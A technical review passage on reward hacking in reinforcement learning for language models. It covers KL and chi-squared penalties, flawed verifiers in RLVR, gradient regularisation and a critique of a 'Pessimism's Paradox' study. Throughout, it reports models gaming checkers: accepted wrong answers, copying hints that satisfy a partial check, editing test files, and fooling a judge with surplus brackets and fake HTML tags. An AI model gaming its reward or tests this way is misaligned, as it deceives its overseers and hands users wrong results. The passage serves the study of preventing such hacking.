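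The reference policy also has to visit the good states sometimes. If it never does, χ² is infinite for any policy that visits them, so the penalty rules out excellent new strategies along with hacks. Occasional visits may not be enough. Laidlaw and colleagues show that, for every r between 0 and 1, there are tasks where some policy improves both rewards by visiting only familiar state-action pairs, yet no policy has a positive bound. In their examples, part of the proxy's variation comes from starting states that the agent can't choose, so the agent can't raise the proxy reward efficiently enough to offset the penalty. The safest choice according to the bound is then to keep the reference policy.

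A more varied reference policy would make more strategies available, but it would also visit more of the states where the proxy is wrong, which could lower r and require a stronger penalty. In the traffic and pandemic tasks, the reference policies imitated human experts or hand-built controllers that already worked tolerably well. A designer with a new task and no such behaviour to imitate would have to find a reference policy first, and would need some measure of true reward to know whether it was good enough.

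## Cases where caution during training did harm

A penalty that keeps a model close to its reference policy, such as the KL penalty, can reduce accuracy if the reference policy is a poor guide. This now matters in practice in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it passes a check and 0 if it fails. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams dropped the KL penalty so their models could move further from the starting point, while the Kimi team kept it for stability.

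Dropping caution is not an easy choice, because checkers make mistakes and a faulty program can pass every test it is given. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model against deliberately flawed checkers and scored every output with an exact checker. Training against one flawed checker produced lower true reward than training on the exact reward in every repeat of the experiment, and a second flawed checker lowered it further.

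### A penalty that preserves the starting mix

Gao and colleagues found that, with learned reward models, the KL penalty acted much like early stopping. With a pass-or-fail checker, the penalty also keeps accepted answers in the same proportions to one another as in the reference policy. The ideal KL-penalised policy weights each answer's reference probability by exp(score/β), and all accepted answers have the same score, so their probabilities rise by the same factor.

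Suppose the reference policy gives the right answer 40% of the time, a wrong answer that the checker accepts 10% of the time, and an answer that the checker rejects the other 50% of the time. At β = 0.3, the ideal policy is right 77% of the time and gives the accepted wrong answer 19% of the time. No value of β can raise its accuracy above 80%.

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied whether ordinary training does better or worse than this, using a problem small enough to compute every probability exactly. A transformer with about 100,000 parameters answered 64 multiplication problems, from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9, by choosing among 100 two-digit strings. For each problem, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. In one condition, every problem had a different accepted wrong answer. In others, groups of problems shared the same one, with groups as large as all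 64 problems. The number of checker errors was the same in every condition.

Programming has examples of both extremes. Exploiting a gap in one problem's tests helps a model only on that problem, while editing the file that contains the tests works on every problem.

The number of problems that accept the same wrong answer matters because every problem updates the same weights. Training compares each answer's reward with the average pass rate V. Suppose a fraction u of the problems accept a certain wrong answer, and the model gives that answer equally often on every problem. The problems that accept it raise its probability with strength u(1 − V), and the others lower it with strength (1 − u)V, so the net effect is u − V. V was about 0.475 at the start, so training should suppress a wrong answer that few problems accept and at first amplify one that most accept. As V approaches 1, training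 suppresses every wrong answer except those that all problems accept.

This simple formula leaves out other effects of shared weights, and it predicted the direction of those effects on individual problems only 53% of the time. A version that accounts for where the model tends to give the wrong answer was right 70% of the time.

Before training, an average of 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. After training without a KL penalty, 2.5% were wrong when each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, and accuracy was 97.4%. When all the problems shared one accepted wrong answer, 16.0% were wrong, with large differences between runs, and accuracy was 84.0%. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, the share of wrong answers no longer depended on how many problems accepted the same wrong answer.

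In the condition with a separate wrong answer for each problem, adding a KL penalty with β = 0.3 returned the share of wrong answers to its starting level, but accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%. This matches the theory almost exactly, since the ideal policy for the starting model's training targets is about 82% accurate at that β. About two-thirds of the loss comes from preserving the starting mix, which limits accuracy to about 87% however weak the penalty is. The rest comes from rejected answers that the penalised model still gives.

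### When the starting mix is worth keeping

For the same reason, a KL penalty helps when training without it would end with a higher share of wrong answers among accepted ones than the reference policy has. When the same wrong answer was accepted on all 64 problems, plain gradient ascent drove accuracy to zero. With Adam, the optimiser in the main experiments, training at three times the usual learning rate raised the share of wrong answers among accepted ones by 60 percentage points. A policy that kept this share at its starting level would have had an accuracy of up to about 87%.

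That benefit is still a prediction, because Li and colleagues varied the penalty at only one learning rate, where the shared wrong answer did not clearly become more common. The helpful suppression also depends on the learning rate, since at the two highest rates training amplified even the wrong answers that only one problem accepted.

Repairing the checker avoids the trade-off, but two repairs that remove the same number of errors can lead to different accuracy. Li and colleagues started with a checker that accepted two wrong answers per problem, one common to all the problems and one specific to each. They compared removing the common answer with removing all the specific ones. Each repair eliminated one error per problem, but accuracy after training was 98.7% with the first and 90.9% with the second, and the gap grew to 38 points at a higher learning rate.

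Li and colleagues used a tiny model and taught it the accepted wrong answers before reinforcement learning began. Nobody has yet measured the same quantities in a large language model, where a shared hack may be a general strategy rather than an identical string.

### Limits on the size of a change

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show more generally that a penalty can limit how much a policy changes without making the change a good one. Under exact gradient ascent, the pass rate minus β times the KL divergence never falls. A policy that starts at the reference therefore has a KL divergence of at most

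(rise in pass rate)/β.

Pinsker's inequality limits the change in the total probability of any group of answers to √(KL/2). For a model that passes half the time, a penalty weight of β = 100 ensures that hacks become at most 5 percentage points more common. But the same limit applies to correct answers, so the model could learn almost nothing. At β = 0.3, the bound is nearly useless because it allows a change of up to 91 points.

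The direction in which a penalty moves probability is a separate problem. Suppose the checker accepts two answers, A and B, but only one is correct. The rewards, samples and model updates are the same whichever one it is, and so is any penalty calculated from the policy, the reference policy and the checker. If the penalty moves probability from A to B, it could be suppressing either a hack or the correct answer, and more data from the same checker cannot show which.

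Moya and colleagues extend this argument to any method that relies only on the training record. In one of their examples, a penalty restores the reference policy's ratio between a correct answer and an accepted wrong one. This undoes progress if training has already made the policy favour the correct answer more strongly than the reference policy does. The KL penalty had this effect in Li's experiment.

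The result rules out a guarantee that holds regardless of which accepted answers are correct, but a penalty can still work on a particular task. Developers often know something relevant, for example that the starting model solves problems honestly far more often than it exploits the tests. A KL penalty is a reasonable way to use that knowledge.

In their language-model experiment, Qwen2-0.5B had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was right in those two places and wrong before them, so copying it earned full reward. They first trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% hacks and 40% rejected answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the model passed the check on 99.4% of test prompts but was correct on only 2.2%.

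Keeping the initial mix of correct answers and hacks would have helped here. If the two had started out equally common on every prompt, the ideal policy under a weak KL penalty would be correct nearly half the time.

A small amount of information about correctness helped far more. Moya and colleagues labelled some of the accepted answers, calculated which change to the weights would make the labelled hacks less likely, and removed the part of that change that would affect the overall pass rate, so any probability the correction takes from hacks must go to correct answers. Accuracy reached 97.2% when they labelled every accepted answer and 95.2% when they labelled a quarter. The labels were exact, and Moya and colleagues warn that sparse or mistaken ones would weaken the method.

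### Penalising the gradient instead of distance

Gradient regularisation is an alternative to the KL penalty that does not tie the policy to its starting point. The idea is that hacks often occupy sharp peaks of the proxy reward, where a small change to the model's weights would lose much of the score. Sharp peaks usually have steep sides, so training penalises the squared length of the average score's gradient to steer the model towards flatter regions.

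The method calculates the gradient, moves the weights a tiny step along it and calculates the gradient again. The difference between the two gradients approximates the correction. In one mathematics run, this lengthened each weight update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the answers.

The table shows percentage accuracy on GSM8K after training with GRPO. In the first two rows, a rule checked the answer and its format. In the last two, a small language model with access to the right answer judged the response.

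| Reward and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, 0.5 billion parameters | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Rule, 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

The KL penalty reduced the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points when a rule checked the answers, but it prevented a collapse in the larger model when the reward came from a judge. Without the penalty, models learned to exploit the judge by adding surplus brackets and invented HTML tags. The 8-point loss reflects the penalty strength used in that run and doesn't apply to every KL penalty, since one close to zero should perform about as well as none.

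The gradient penalty did best in every row. On open-ended instructions, it also gave a 3-billion-parameter model a win rate of 59.2%, compared with 52.8% for the KL penalty and 44.2% for no penalty. GPT-4.1 nano supplied both the training preferences and the final judgments in that test, so the test would not detect hacks that exploit GPT-4.1 nano's preferences.

Some of the improvement may have little to do with reward hacking. In the most difficult group of MATH problems, accuracy fell from 15.2% to 14.3% between steps 250 and 1,000 without a penalty, but rose from 15.4% to 16.2% with the gradient penalty. The paper describes the decline as reward hacking, with the model focusing on easy questions. But the reward checked whether answers were right, so overfitting or unstable training could explain the decline equally well.

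### Flat regions can be wrong too

The theory behind gradient regularisation assumes that outputs vary continuously, that the policy adds Gaussian noise of a fixed size, and that similar outputs have similar true rewards. Moya and colleagues point out that their analysis of RLVR makes none of these assumptions. Text consists of discrete tokens, and changing one digit can make a correct solution wrong. The gradient regularisation paper acknowledges this difficulty and warns that its method could favour flat but incorrect regions.

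With a pass-or-fail checker, such regions are easy to find. The gradient of the pass rate contains the factor 1 − V, so it usually shrinks as the model approaches a perfect score, whether its answers are correct or hacked. A model like Moya's, with 99.4% of its answers accepted but only 2.2% correct, has little gradient to penalise. If the checker accepts everything, the gradient is zero and the penalty has no effect.

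Moya and colleagues tested the gradient penalty in small simulated decision problems where correct answers and hacks started out equally likely. Hacks became more common both with and without it. In a second set of simulations, even the strongest setting reduced hacks without also reducing correct answers at less than a quarter of the recorded times. Nothing in these problems made hacks sharper than correct answers, so the results do not contradict the GSM8K findings. They suggest that the method depends on hacks losing their reward easily, as strings of odd brackets might, and would offer little protection against a robust exploit.

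### A claimed paradox from three training runs

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) go further in *Pessimism's Paradox*, claiming that cautious training in one stage makes reward hacking worse in the next. They trained Qwen3-14B on preference pairs with DPO at three values of β, where a larger β keeps the policy closer to its reference. They then trained each model on GSM8K problems to maximize the average score of three small reward models, and measured the true reward by answer accuracy.

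| β in preference training | Measured hacking | Disagreement between reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

Both measurements rise with β, and the paper reports a perfect rank correlation between β and hacking, with p below 0.05. However, three results have only six possible orders. If β had no effect and every order were equally likely, the predicted order would occur one time in six, so this test cannot give a one-sided p-value below about 0.17. The paper reports a single value for each setting, although its checklist for later studies includes using at least three random seeds.

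Sahoo and colleagues also fit a curve with three adjustable parameters to the three points and derive a safe upper limit of β = 1.08. They acknowledge that such a fit is exact by construction. The fit therefore gives no independent support for the limit.

### What the hacking score measures

At each step, the score is the proxy reward divided by the absolute value of its starting value, minus the accuracy divided by its starting value. Only the positive gaps are added up over the run. The gap was negative for most of training, so the total excludes most of the run.

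In the run with the lowest β, the gap fell to about −3 million. By the paper's own definition, a negative gap means that accuracy grew more, relative to its starting value, than the proxy reward did, although the paper interprets it as the proxy overestimating true performance. The formula adds about 0.00000012 to each starting value to avoid division by zero, so a rise in accuracy from zero to 36% would produce a gap of almost exactly −3 million. The most extreme movement in the experiment may therefore have been a large improvement in accuracy.

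Dividing by the starting proxy reward causes a similar problem. A 1-point increase adds 10 to the gap if the reward started at 0.1, but only 0.5 if it started at 2. The three models had different preference training and may have started with different rewards, so the same behaviour could give them very different hacking scores.

### The proposed mechanism

Sahoo and colleagues attribute the rise in hacking to a larger β making a model's outputs less varied, which pushes them away from the reward models' training data and into areas where the reward models disagree. Their measurements support only the last step. Entropy, a measure of how varied the outputs are, was between 0.81 and 0.82 for all three models before the second stage. Outputs from the most cautious model were closer to the reward models' training data. Disagreement did increase, from 1.80 to 2.09, but this is small compared with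 the nearly fivefold rise in measured hacking, and disagreement can miss errors that reward models share.

The paper's proposition and its proof contradict each other. The proposition is that entropy falls or stays level as β rises. The derivation in the proof shows that entropy rises or stays level, but the paper presents this as confirmation of the proposition.

Even the corrected direction does not always hold, because the derivation leaves out a term for the reference policy. For example, if that policy gives two answers probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the reward favours the rarer one, lowering β first brings the probabilities closer together, which raises entropy. Once the favoured answer passes 50%, lowering β further reduces entropy.

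The second stage also differed between the runs because its distance penalty was proportional to the β from the first stage. For policies at the same typical distance from their starting points, the penalty was nearly eight times stronger in the most cautious run than in the least cautious one. A stronger penalty might have slowed the improvement in accuracy and so widened the gap between proxy and true reward. The experiment cannot separate that effect from the effect of preference training.

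The remaining evidence is one run per setting. The model with the most cautious preference training scored highest on a questionable measure, and its reward models disagreed slightly more. A cautious first stage might still fail to protect a model that later trains on a different reward. Testing this would require the same second-stage penalty for every model, several seeds per setting, and separate curves for accuracy and proxy reward.
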